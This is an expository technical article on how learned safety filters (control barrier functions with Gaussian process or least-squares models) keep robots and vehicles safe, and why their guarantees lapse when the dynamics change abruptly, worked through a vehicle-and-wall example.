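# Safety guarantees of online-learned control models after an abrupt change in the dynamics

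## What does a learned safety model guarantee while the dynamics stay the same?

A safety filter is software that sits between a machine's ordinary controller and its motors. It lets most commands through and corrects those that would take the machine into a forbidden state, such as a car hitting a wall. To judge a command, the filter needs a model of the dynamics, meaning how the machine will move given its current state and the command. Engineers seldom know the dynamics fully, because friction, wind, payload and wear add terms that no design document contains. Control researchers have built filters that learn these missing terms from measurements while the machine runs, and have proved that such filters keep the machine safe with high probability. The proofs usually assume that the dynamics stay fixed, but a dropped payload, an icy patch or a failed actuator can change them in a fraction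 of a second. Which guarantees are lost after such a change depends on what the proofs established before it.

### Safe sets and control barrier functions

Let the state of the system (its positions, speeds and angles) be x and the command be u. The designer describes the allowed states with a function h. The safe set consists of all x with h(x) ≥ 0, and its edge is where h(x) = 0. For a vehicle approaching a wall, h can be its distance from the wall in metres. Safety means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it, a property called forward invariance.

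The classical test for this property goes back to the 1940s. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recount, Nagumo showed that a set with a smooth edge is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on that edge. The test is silent about the interior, and a controller built on it alone may run at full speed until it reaches the edge and then switch abruptly. Later authors went to the other extreme and required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would forbid the vehicle from ever moving closer to the wall. The modern control barrier function (CBF) sits between the two. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

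dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here α is a positive constant, in units of one per second, though the general theory allows any increasing function of h that passes through zero. The function h is a CBF if at every state at least one available command satisfies the inequality. With α = 1 per second, a vehicle 2 m from the wall may approach it at up to 2 m/s, and a vehicle 0.5 m away may approach at up to 0.5 m/s.

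This condition suffices because a quantity that falls at exactly the permitted rate follows h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks forever without reaching zero, and a quantity that obeys the inequality can never drop below that curve. Outside the safe set, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the inequality forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues stress this point in their 2019 overview, because noise and modelling errors sometimes push a real system out of the safe set, and a controller that respects the condition then brings it back.

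The safety filter turns the condition into a small optimisation. Take dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without any command and g describes how commands act. Given a desired command u_des from the ordinary controller, the filter solves, many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt, written out by the chain rule. If u_des satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged; otherwise, the filter returns the nearest command that does. Because u enters the constraint linearly, finding that command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on u, the solution is an explicit formula. The same filter, including the linear term −αh, appears in recent work such as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026).

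### When part of the dynamics is unknown

The constraint contains f. If the designer does not know part of f, the filter cannot compute dh/dt for a candidate command, so it cannot check whether the command is allowed.

A safety filter can handle unknown dynamics by assuming the worst case. Suppose the gap to the wall obeys dh/dt = u + d, where d is an unknown push from wind or a slope, and the designer knows only that d lies between −1 and 1 m/s. A filter that requires u − 1 ≥ −αh is then safe for any push in that range. However, with α = 1 per second, it stops the vehicle one metre from the wall even when d = 0. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, give this conservatism as a reason to learn the unknown part instead, since measurements can shrink the range of pushes the filter has to guard against.

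To guarantee that the true condition holds, a filter needs both an estimate of d and a bound on the estimate's error. If it inserts only the estimate into the constraint, it violates the true condition whenever the estimate errs in the wrong direction, even slightly.

### Gaussian process regression and its confidence band

Gaussian process (GP) regression supplies both. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that expresses how similar the designer expects the values of f to be at two states x and x′. A common choice is close to its maximum for neighbouring states and falls towards zero for distant ones. The data are N states x₁, …, x_N with noisy measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, where the noise has variance s². (If f has several components, each gets its own GP.) The prediction at any state x, and the variance that goes with it, are

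μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where y is the list of measurements, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured state, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured states, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements, and those taken near x usually count for most. The variance starts at k(x, x), the uncertainty before any data, and each measurement near x subtracts from it. If all N measurements come from a single state where k = 1, the formula reduces to σ² = s²/(N + s²). With noise of standard deviation 0.5, σ falls from 1 to 0.45 after one measurement and to 0.05 after a hundred. The measured values y do not occur in the formula for σ² at all, only the places where the system took them, which becomes important once old and new measurements disagree.

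The confidence band is the range μ(x) ± βσ(x), and the safety proofs need it in a strong form:

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x ) ≥ 1 − δ

The words "for all x" are inside the probability because the bound must hold at every state simultaneously. The filter uses the model to steer the system, so the states it visits depend on the model's errors, and a bound that held with 99% probability at each state separately would guarantee little about a whole trajectory. A filter that learns online also needs the bound to hold after every new measurement. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) obtain both properties in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*. They prove the bound on a fine grid of states, use the smoothness of the kernel to cover the gaps, and divide the permitted failure probability δ over time. The N-th measurement gets a share of 6δ/(π²N²), and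 these shares sum to δ over infinitely many measurements, so the total never exceeds δ however long the system runs.

Everything then hangs on β. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, use

β = √( 2‖f‖² + 300 γ ln³((N + 1)/δ) )

which they take from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). The norm ‖f‖ is that of the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that the kernel can build. It measures how complicated f is in the kernel's terms. The quantity γ, the information gain, measures how much N measurements can reveal about f. The formula is very cautious. For a hundred measurements, δ = 0.01, γ = 1 and a norm of 1, it gives β of about 485, so that the band is nearly five hundred standard deviations wide on each side. A later formula, which Capone, Cosner and colleagues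 (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use, gives about 2.8 for the same numbers and noise of standard deviation 0.5.

Even the tighter formulas need an upper bound on ‖f‖. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently derive such a bound from the knowledge engineers typically have, and experiments with a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) calls the missing bound a severe obstacle and tries to estimate the norm from data. Many practitioners instead multiply σ by a constant and use the result as the band, according to the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025). This may work well, but the theorem does not cover it.

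### The safety theorem and what it assumes

To use the band, the filter replaces the unknown f by the least favourable function that the band permits:

∇h(x)·(μ(x) + g(x)u) − Σⱼ |∂h/∂xⱼ| βⱼσⱼ(x) ≥ −α h(x)

The sum, taken over the components of the state, is the largest amount by which errors within the band could lower dh/dt. It is larger where the model has less data, so the filter interferes more there and keeps the system further from the edge.

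If the true f lies inside the band everywhere, any command that passes the worst-case test also satisfies the true barrier condition, and the system stays in the safe set for all time. The band contains f with probability at least 1 − δ, so the system is safe for all time with at least that probability. Jagtap and colleagues proved a version of this usual theorem with a stricter barrier condition that does not let the system approach the edge at all. Their probability is (1 − δ)ⁿ for a state with n components, because each component has its own band. For two components and δ = 0.01, that is about 98%.

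This argument can fail only if the band does not contain f, so the guarantee is as strong for a year of operation as for a minute. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) gives a weaker guarantee, which covers one interval at a time. Its method learns the dynamics online and requires the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability p during each interval between two updates of the command. To cover the time within an interval, the filter requires a small margin at each update and calculates how long the margin will last. With p = 0.99, simply adding up the permitted failure probabilities leaves no guarantee after a hundred intervals. The method also treats f as a random draw from the GP, which avoids the norm bound but requires the designer's prior to be right.

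The form with 1 − δ for the whole run remains the common aim. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) pursues it for a system that learns without ever being reset, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) for a learning agent with a precomputed backup policy. Details differ from paper to paper, but the theorem typically rests on the following conditions:

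- The system starts inside the safe set, and the designer knows h.
- At every state the system reaches, some command passes the worst-case test.
- The filter recomputes its command often enough, and the command varies smoothly with the state.
- The measurement noise is independent from one measurement to the next and of a known type, for instance Gaussian with a known variance.
- The unknown f belongs to the function family of a known kernel, and its norm lies below a known bound.
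- The function f is fixed in time: every past measurement came from the same f that will govern the system from now on.

The second condition can fail when the model is very uncertain, since a wide band may rule out every command. Most methods then rely on a safe backup controller, but Capone and colleagues do without one. When no command passes, their algorithm tries the command that looks most promising for raising h, measures the result, updates the model and tests again. They prove that, under their conditions, a finite number of these trials is enough to find a command that passes before the system reaches the edge. Separately, Gutierrez and Hoagg assume that the noise has a known limit, so their error bound holds with certainty, with no δ.

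All of these guarantees assume that the dynamics stay the same, but hardly any paper states this assumption. The theorem of Capone and colleagues cites six numbered assumptions, none of which refers to time. They assume constant dynamics implicitly by writing f(x), a function of the state alone. Gutierrez and Hoagg do the same, although their method deletes earlier measurements while the system runs. It keeps a fixed number of data points, a hundred in their simulations of a pendulum and a wheeled robot, and adds a new one every millisecond. To make room, it removes a point that has little influence on the current prediction or that closely resembles the others. The deletion is meant to limit memory and computing time, and it doesn't take age into account, so a measurement from an hour ago can stay in the model indefinitely if no other point covers its region.

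### Drift, abrupt change and switching

The dynamics can change in several ways, and a method that handles one kind of change may fail on another. Here f_t is the unknown function at sampling step t, and a regime is a period in which f_t stays the same.

Under drift, f_t differs slightly from f_{t−1} at every step, as when tyres wear down, a battery loses voltage or an aircraft burns fuel. Old measurements gradually become less useful, and a designer who knows the maximum change per step can calculate how fast.

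An abrupt change is a jump from one regime to another within one sampling step, at a time not known in advance, such as when a drone drops its payload or a control surface jams. Measurements from just before the jump may be as misleading as those from an hour before, and the new dynamics may resemble nothing in the data. The total change need not be larger than under drift. A push that grows by 0.6 m/s over ten minutes, sampled fifty times a second, changes by 0.00002 m/s per step, while a jump of the same size adds the full 0.6 m/s in one step.

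Switching among known regimes is a milder version of the abrupt change. The jumps are just as sudden, but the designer has a list of the possible functions, such as one for each gear or each load a robot may carry, and only has to find out which one applies. Proofs for such systems often also assume a dwell time, which is a minimum time between switches.

### A vehicle and a wall

The vehicle from above, with numbers attached, makes these statements concrete. Its gap to the wall is h metres and obeys dh/dt = u + d. The command u is a speed, positive when it opens the gap, and can take any value. The filter does not know the push d. It works with an estimate d̂ and an error band ε, and requires

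u + d̂ − ε ≥ −αh

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Barrier constant α | 1 per second |
| Error band ε | 0.1 m/s |
| Measurements of d | 50 per second |
| Standard deviation of the noise in each measurement | 0.5 m/s |
| Push d before the jump | 0 m/s |
| Push d after the jump | −0.6 m/s |

The vehicle measures d by comparing its actual speed with its command. Since d does not depend on the state, GP regression gives nearly the plain average of all measurements, whose error has standard deviation 0.5/√N m/s after N measurements. After one second this is 0.07 m/s, and the probability that the error is within 0.1 m/s is only about 84%. The vehicle therefore first collects ten seconds of data, or 500 measurements, well away from the wall. The probability that the average of N measurements is off by more than 0.1 m/s is at most 2e^(−0.02N). Summing this bound over N = 500 and every larger N gives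 0.0046, so with probability above 99.5% the estimate stays within 0.1 m/s of d from then on, as long as d does not change.

Within that event the filter is safe. Every command it passes satisfies u ≥ −αh − d̂ + ε, and therefore

dh/dt = u + d ≥ −αh + ε − (d̂ − d) ≥ −αh

The last step requires only that |d̂ − d| ≤ ε. By the earlier argument, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so the vehicle never touches the wall.

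Suppose the ordinary controller commands 1 m/s towards the wall from a gap of 3 m, and the estimate is exact. The filter lets the command through for 1.9 seconds, until the gap is 1.1 m. It then slows the vehicle so that the gap after t more seconds is 0.1 + e^(−t) metres. After three seconds of slowing, the gap is 15 cm, and it settles towards 10 cm. An error of up to ε in the estimate would put this resting point between 0 and 20 cm, which is still safe. The worst-case filter kept the vehicle 1 m from the wall, so learning has brought it 90 cm closer. The vehicle is at this closer distance, and its estimate is an average of hundreds of measurements of a push of zero, when d jumps to −0.6 m/s, six times the error the filter allows for.

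## Why does the guarantee lapse when the dynamics jump?

From the moment of the jump, the vehicle's measurements of the push average −0.6 m/s, while its estimate is still near zero. In GP regression, the error band keeps narrowing despite this conflict, whereas a wider band would make the filter move the vehicle away from the wall. A better estimator could fix this, but at the instant of a change every controller, whatever its estimator, faces a further difficulty that only an assumption about the change itself can resolve.

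### Contradicting data do not widen the band

The reason is that the formula for σ²(x) contains the kernel, the noise variance and the measured states, but not the measured values. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the formula and extends it to the covariance between predictions at two different points. An engineer can therefore plot the width of the band before the measurements exist. *On Integrating Prior Knowledge into Gaussian Processes for Prognostic Health Monitoring* (2022) does this for a growing crack. It shows how wide the 95% interval for the crack's length at 90,000 cycles will be at each earlier time, before anyone has measured that crack. The centre of the interval does depend on the measured values.

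It follows that a measurement that contradicts the model narrows the band exactly as much as one that agrees with it. Suppose the vehicle has taken 1,000 measurements when the push jumps, and takes 25 more in the half second after the jump. GP regression here amounts to a plain average, so the estimate is about

d̂ = (1,000 × 0 + 25 × (−0.6)) / 1,025 ≈ −0.015 m/s

The stated standard error is 0.5/√1,025, or about 0.016 m/s. The true error is 0.6 − 0.015, or about 0.585 m/s, which is more than 37 standard errors.

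The formula 0.5/√N assumes that the errors in the readings are independent and scatter around zero, so averaging removes most of them. The first thousand readings met this assumption as measurements of the old push. But they are all about 0.6 m/s too high as measurements of the new push, and averaging can't remove an error they share. The confidence theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies because it assumes that one function produced all the data.

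New measurements correct the estimate slowly. After m of them the error is 600/(1,000 + m) m/s, so it takes 5,000 measurements, or 100 seconds, to bring the error back within the 0.1 m/s that the filter allows for. The stated standard error also shrinks, so the true error comes within two standard errors only after about two hours. Meanwhile, the ordinary controller still commands 1 m/s towards the wall, and the filter corrects that command only as far as its condition requires. While the estimate has barely changed, the condition requires no speed away from the wall at 10 cm, and only about 0.1 m/s at the wall itself. The push towards the wall is 0.6 m/s, so a vehicle resting 10 cm from the wall reaches it after 0.18 seconds and nine new measurements.

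When the unknown function depends on the state, the band is narrowest where the system has spent the most time. If a machine has worked near one spot for an hour, its band is tightest and its distance from the edge is smallest at that spot, which is also where it is most likely to be when the dynamics jump. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, call this the stale data problem and derive an error bound with a separate term for the change. In their simulation of a pendulum whose motor rapidly loses strength, a model trained on all past data stayed biased towards the old dynamics and failed to adapt.

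The width depends on the measured values only if the software re-estimates the model's parameters, such as the noise level, as data arrive. For the vehicle, this has almost no effect. Re-estimating the noise from all 1,025 measurements raises its standard deviation from 0.500 to about 0.508 m/s, and the standard error from 0.0156 to 0.0159 m/s. The safety theorem also assumes that the kernel and the noise are known in advance, so it does not cover a filter that re-estimates them.

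### Bounds that can only tighten

Some safe-learning methods do not let the band widen under any circumstances. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, tune the controller of a robot arm by trial and error. After the n-th trial they compute a confidence interval Qₙ for each safety quantity and keep only its overlap with all earlier ones:

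Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∩ Qₙ

While the function stays fixed, this rule does not weaken the guarantee. If every interval contains the true value, so does their overlap, which is at least as narrow as the narrowest of them. The rule also ensures that a setting once counted as safe is still counted as safe later. Baumann and colleagues take this requirement from SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm for the same task. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints, and its analysis also requires each pair of bounds to lie inside the previous pair.

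After a jump, the rule prevents a recovery that would otherwise be slow. Suppose the vehicle's estimate is exactly zero at the jump, with a band from −0.1 to 0.1 m/s. New data pull the average down, and each new band lies a little lower, but the overlap cannot reach below −0.1. After ten seconds the average is −0.2, its band runs from −0.3 to −0.1, and the overlap has shrunk to a single point, which disappears a moment later. The plain average would have been accurate enough again after 100 seconds, but the overlap can never contain the new true value of −0.6. Deleting every old measurement would not help, because the old interval would still limit the overlap.

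An empty overlap proves that some assumption has failed, but ten seconds is far too late here. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) allows the safe set to shrink and stops the algorithm if the set becomes empty. Stopping is sensible between trials on a test bench, but a moving vehicle still needs a command after the algorithm stops.

Methods that learn a few unknown constants, rather than a whole function, often have the same one-way rule. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) keeps a set of possible values for the unknown parameters, such as an aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients. Each batch of measurements rules out some values, and the method intersects the old set with those that remain. The proof that the uncertainty never grows starts from the true parameter lying in every set, which assumes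 that the parameter stays constant for the whole run. If the parameter jumps to a value that the method has already ruled out, no later measurement can bring that value back. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the standard formulation. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) still gives repeated intersection as its example of how to obtain the set.

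The rule that the set of possible parameters can only shrink is hard to drop. The filter of Lopez and colleagues keeps the system a minimum distance from the edge of the safe region, and this distance increases with the largest possible parameter error. Their proof that updates preserve safety requires that this error never increase. If the set grew again, the required distance would increase immediately, and a system at the old minimum would be too close to the edge.

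### Two worlds with the same data

The following argument applies to any controller, even one with all of these problems fixed and the best possible estimator.

1. In world A the push stays at zero for ever. In world B it is zero until some time T and −0.6 m/s from then on.
2. Until T the dynamics in the two worlds are the same, so with the same noise the vehicle records the same data.
3. A controller can use only the data it has. Its command at time T is therefore the same in both worlds.
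4. The first measurement that could differ arrives one sampling step later, when that command has already moved the vehicle.
5. The vehicle's position at T and its command at T must therefore be safe in both worlds. Since the jump may come at any time, this holds at every step of the run.

Requiring safety only with high probability does not remove the problem. Suppose the vehicle stands still 1 cm from the wall at time T. In world B, the new push moves it 1.2 cm within one sampling step of 0.02 seconds, so it hits the wall before any measurement can reveal the jump. The two worlds are identical before T, so the vehicle is equally likely to be in that position at T in both. If the controller avoids the wall with 99% probability in world B, the vehicle can therefore be in that position in world A with a probability of at most 1%. The possibility of B restricts the controller even in world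 A, where the dynamics never change.

With noisy measurements, the worlds remain hard to tell apart even after T. In world A, about 12% of readings are −0.6 m/s or lower by chance, so one such reading is weak evidence. The command must stay acceptable in both worlds until the evidence is strong enough, and the required margin depends on how long that takes. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) makes "until the data differ" precise for systems with bounded noise. It calls a normal model and a fault model T-distinguishable if no sequence of T data points could have come from both, and proves that its detector then needs at most T steps. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite number of steps gives certainty for the vehicle.

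Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, formalizes this kind of reasoning as a theorem. A single decision rule must be safe under every model that was plausible at the start. Saligrama calls an action a commitment if, under one of those models, no safe continuation exists after it. Evidence against that model must arrive before the action, because the measurement the action produces comes too late to justify it.

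One of Saligrama's examples shows that waiting may not help. In each round, a device earns a reward equal to its command u. If the device is worn, each command also uses up θu² of a limited heat reserve, and if it is healthy, θ is zero. The controller measures θu plus noise. Suppose that θ = 1 for the worn device, the reserve is 10, the noise has standard deviation 1, commands are at most 1, and there are 1,000 rounds. A controller can earn 1,000 if the device is known to be healthy, but at most 100 if it must always stay within the worn device's reserve. To exceed that reserve with a one-in-a-million risk, the controller needs evidence with odds of about a million to one, or 13.8 on Saligrama's natural logarithmic scale. But heat and information both grow with u², so it can collect at most 5 before it must decide whether to exceed the reserve, however it spreads its commands across the rounds.

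In other systems, the controller can gather evidence safely. The vehicle can measure the push at any distance from the wall, and in Saligrama's braking example the hardest braking is both safe and informative. Saligrama's models stay fixed during a run, so the theorem does not cover jumps directly. But a jump is an extreme case of the same problem, because data from before the jump contain no evidence about it.

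### What a guarantee has to assume

So far, world B has contained a push of only −0.6 m/s. If the push could take any value, no controller could guarantee safety, because for every distance from the wall and every command, some push would drive the vehicle into the wall within one sampling step. For a vehicle standing 3 m from the wall, a push of −150 m/s would be enough.

Safe learning methods face this problem at start-up. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) points out that safe learning is impossible with no knowledge of the dynamics, because for any starting point, some conceivable system would leave the safe region. It therefore begins with a set of possible dynamics and calls a starting state safe only if it is safe under every member of the set that fits the data so far. For the same reason, Baumann and colleagues assume that the user supplies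 some settings known to be safe. An abrupt change recreates the start-up problem at an unknown moment, when the system may be near the edge of the safe region. The designer has to specify in advance what changes are possible, and researchers have used several kinds of assumption to do this.

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) assumes that every system a fault could produce lies in a known, bounded set of parameters and remains controllable. This excludes faults beyond the expected range and a complete loss of control. The filter can then guard against the worst system in that set. If the vehicle's designer knows that the push never exceeds 0.6 m/s in either direction, a filter that requires u − 0.6 ≥ −αh is safe before, during and after any jump. With α = 1 per second and no push, the vehicle rests 60 cm from the wall, compared with 10 cm under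 the learned filter.

**A bound on the speed of change.** Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, study a learner that must choose each action before it sees the constraint that the action has to satisfy. If the constraint value g moves by at most δ per round (here a rate of change, not a failure probability), an action that satisfied the last constraint with δ to spare also satisfies the next:

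g_t(x) ≤ g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0

An algorithm built on this tightening provably never violates a constraint. For the slow drift described earlier, δ would be 0.00002 m/s and the tightening negligible. To cover the jump, δ would have to be 0.6 m/s at every step, which gives the worst-case filter again. A bound on the speed of change that is small enough to be useful therefore excludes abrupt changes. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025), which plans how one spacecraft can free a structure on another, applies the same idea to a parameter set that would otherwise only shrink, enlarging it to allow for parameters that vary with time.

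If the designer can list every possible regime, the filter can check its command against each of them. This does not cover faults that nobody anticipated. AL-Sunni and colleagues require slightly less than a complete list. At every step, at least one model on the list must predict a safety margin in the barrier condition no larger than the true one. When the command affects h only after several steps, as when a driver controls acceleration rather than speed, they also assume that the change does not by itself make an intermediate barrier condition fail.

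A car example shows why such a condition matters. At 2 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 0.5 m, so a gap of 0.6 m to a wall is enough. If ice halves the braking, the car needs 1 m and will hit the wall, even if its controller detects the ice instantly and has the right model on its list.

A **dwell time**, or minimum time between changes, rules out a second jump before the controller has recovered from the first. *Invariance in Constrained Switching* (2017) uses a dwell time and a known set of modes to compute regions that the system never leaves. A dwell time alone cannot restore the guarantee, because the controller fails in world B after only one jump.

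*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) assumes a backup controller that is safe in every mode, which excludes any fault that no single controller can handle. The algorithm switches to the backup when measurements depart from the model's predictions, whereas ordinary SafeOpt crashed some of the quadcopters after a change. The backup protects the system only once it is running, so the paper also assumes that every relevant change triggers the switch and that the controller in use when the change happens does not cause a failure in the new mode. This last condition is an assumption that fills the gap identified by the two-worlds argument.

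### Is the problem ill-posed?

Holzapfel and colleagues write that seeking prior safety guarantees under arbitrary changes is in general "an ill-posed problem", and that some assumptions are necessary. If "arbitrary" means that the new dynamics can be anything, the two-worlds argument supports this claim, and "impossible" would be more exact than "ill-posed".

A safety guarantee can hold even when changes come at any time and in any order, if the possible modes are known. *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (Anand, Jungers and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that may switch between known modes at every step, with no minimum time between switches and no detector to identify them. In the simplest case, the proof uses one function B that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases under any mode. If such a function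 exists, B stays at or below zero whatever the sequence of switches, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

That result is limited because a single function may not exist even for a safe system, so the paper also allows several functions linked by a graph of the possible switching sequences. The graph must cover every sequence, because for any graph that leaves one out, there is an unsafe system that passes the test. The method is also limited to verifying modes whose behaviour is already fixed, and it does not learn while the system runs.

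A large abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee, as Hamoud and colleagues write in their list of assumptions. Their introduction overstates this by saying that abrupt changes would make meaningful bounds on safety impossible. If the push is bounded by 0.6 m/s, the vehicle's worst-case filter stays safe even when the push jumps at every sampling step. To guarantee this, the filter keeps the vehicle 50 cm farther from the wall than learning had allowed. A controller that tries to regain this distance by learning has to respond to each jump before the vehicle reaches the wall.

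## Does discarding old data restore the guarantee?

The vehicle's plain average takes 100 seconds to recover from the jump. One remedy is to reduce the influence of old readings routinely, without waiting for signs of a change. *Weighted Gaussian Process Bandits for Non-stationary Environments* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways of doing this. Restarting deletes all data at fixed intervals. A sliding window keeps only the latest w measurements. Weighting keeps every measurement but multiplies its weight by a forgetting factor λ < 1 at each step. Each method shortens the time during which the filter acts on a false estimate, but none eliminates it, and all give up some of the protection the filter had while the dynamics stayed the same.

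### Recursive least squares with a forgetting factor

Recursive least squares (RLS) is a standard algorithm for estimating unknown constants while a system runs. Suppose that each measurement y_k equals φ_kᵀθ plus noise, where θ lists the unknown constants and the regressor φ_k lists the known quantities that multiply them. With a forgetting factor, the estimate θ̂_k minimises the weighted sum of squared errors

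Σᵢ λ^(k−i) (yᵢ − φᵢᵀθ)²

apart from a starting term that fades away. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, give the update, which needs no stored data:

R_k = λR_{k−1} + φ_kφ_kᵀ

θ̂_k = θ̂_{k−1} + R_k⁻¹φ_k (y_k − φ_kᵀθ̂_{k−1})

The matrix R measures how much information the weighted data contain about each constant. Its inverse P, the covariance matrix, represents the remaining uncertainty and determines how far a surprising measurement moves the estimate. Without forgetting (λ = 1), R only grows. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) proves that P then converges to zero if the data remain informative, so the estimator eventually stops adapting. With λ below 1, each step removes a little old information before adding new information.

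The vehicle has a single unknown, the push d, and its regressor is always 1. R therefore settles at 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ). This is the effective memory of the estimator, and for λ = 0.98 it is 50 measurements, or one second. The update becomes

d̂_k = λd̂_{k−1} + (1 − λ)y_k

Subtracting the true push from both sides shows that each new error equals λ times the old error plus (1 − λ) times the noise in the latest measurement. If the push jumps by Δ, the error starts at Δ and averages Δλ^k after k measurements.

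The same rule gives the noise in the estimate. In the long run the variance v of the error is the same before and after an update, so v = λ²v + (1 − λ)²s², where s is the standard deviation of a single measurement. Solving for v gives

v = s²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

A smaller forgetting factor λ speeds up the recovery but makes the estimate noisier. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) applies such a factor to the error statistics of a car's model and derives the λ that minimizes the mean squared error. The derivation assumes that these statistics vary smoothly and at a limited rate, so it does not cover a sudden loss of grip, although the paper gives changing road conditions as the reason for forgetting.

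### Recovery time and noise in the vehicle example

The push jumps by 0.6 m/s and the filter allows for an error of 0.1 m/s, so λ^k has to fall to one sixth. With λ = 0.98 this takes 89 measurements, or 1.8 seconds, and the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.05 m/s. With λ = 0.9 it takes about 17 measurements, or 0.34 seconds, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.11 m/s, which is more than the error the filter allows for.

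A sliding window of 100 measurements performs much like λ = 0.98. Each new measurement replaces an old one, so the error falls linearly and disappears after 100 measurements, whereas exponential forgetting always leaves a small remainder. *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (2025) combines the two by forgetting exponentially inside a moving window, and tests this on disturbances in an electricity grid.

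| Data the estimator uses | Time until the average error is within 0.1 m/s | Noise in the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with 1,000 measurements from before the jump | 100 s | 0.016 m/s and falling |
| Forgetting factor 0.98 | 1.8 s | 0.05 m/s |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.34 s | 0.11 m/s |
| Sliding window of 100 measurements | 1.7 s | 0.05 m/s |
| Restart every 500 measurements | up to 8.3 s | 0.5 m/s after a restart, 0.02 m/s before the next |

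With restarts, the recovery time depends on when the jump happens. A jump just after a restart does little harm, because the estimator holds few old readings. The worst time for a jump is 1.7 seconds after a restart, because the estimate then stays wrong for the remaining 8.3 seconds of the interval. Each restart also leaves the filter without an estimate, even if the dynamics haven't changed. Until it has new data, the filter has to assume the largest possible push and move the vehicle away from the wall.

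These recovery times are too long for a vehicle that rests 10 cm from the wall. With λ = 0.98 it hits the wall 0.20 seconds after the jump, hardly later than without forgetting. With λ = 0.9 and no noise, it would come within about 2 cm of the wall and then move back.

The noise is a problem even if the push never changes. Unlike the plain average, an estimate with λ = 0.98 does not become more accurate over time. Its noise stays at 0.05 m/s, so the error exceeds 0.1 m/s about 5% of the time. The gap to the wall smooths out part of this noise but still varies around 10 cm with a standard deviation of about 3.5 cm. If the ordinary controller keeps commanding 1 m/s towards the wall, the vehicle touches the wall every five or six minutes on average. With λ = 0.9, it touches the wall about twice a minute.

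A wider band solves this for a run of known length. The vehicle takes 180,000 measurements in an hour. Setting the band at 5.4 standard deviations, or 0.27 m/s for λ = 0.98, keeps the probability of leaving it at any point in that hour below 1%. The vehicle then rests 27 cm from the wall, which also gives it more time after a jump.

Forgetting stops the band from narrowing indefinitely, but, as in GP regression, data that contradict the model still do not widen it. For the vehicle with λ = 0.98, P is 0.02 before, during and after the jump. The corresponding standard error is 0.07 m/s, even when the estimate is wrong by 0.6 m/s.

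### Persistent excitation and covariance wind-up

The vehicle measures its one unknown constant at every step. When a system has several unknowns, a measurement may contain no information about some of them. Suppose the wheels slip, so that the gap changes at the rate u + cu + d, with an unknown slip coefficient c. The regressor is now (1, u). While the vehicle stands still with u = 0, its measurements contain information only about d.

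Control theorists call a sequence of regressors persistently exciting if there are a number of steps N and a constant a > 0 such that

φ_kφ_kᵀ + … + φ_{k+N}φ_{k+N}ᵀ ⪰ aI for every k

In words, every stretch of N + 1 measurements contains at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of the unknowns. Lai and Bernstein explain that if the regressors also stay below some fixed size, P remains between two positive limits. The upper limit prevents erratic estimates. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) also points out that the lower limit preserves some ability to adapt.

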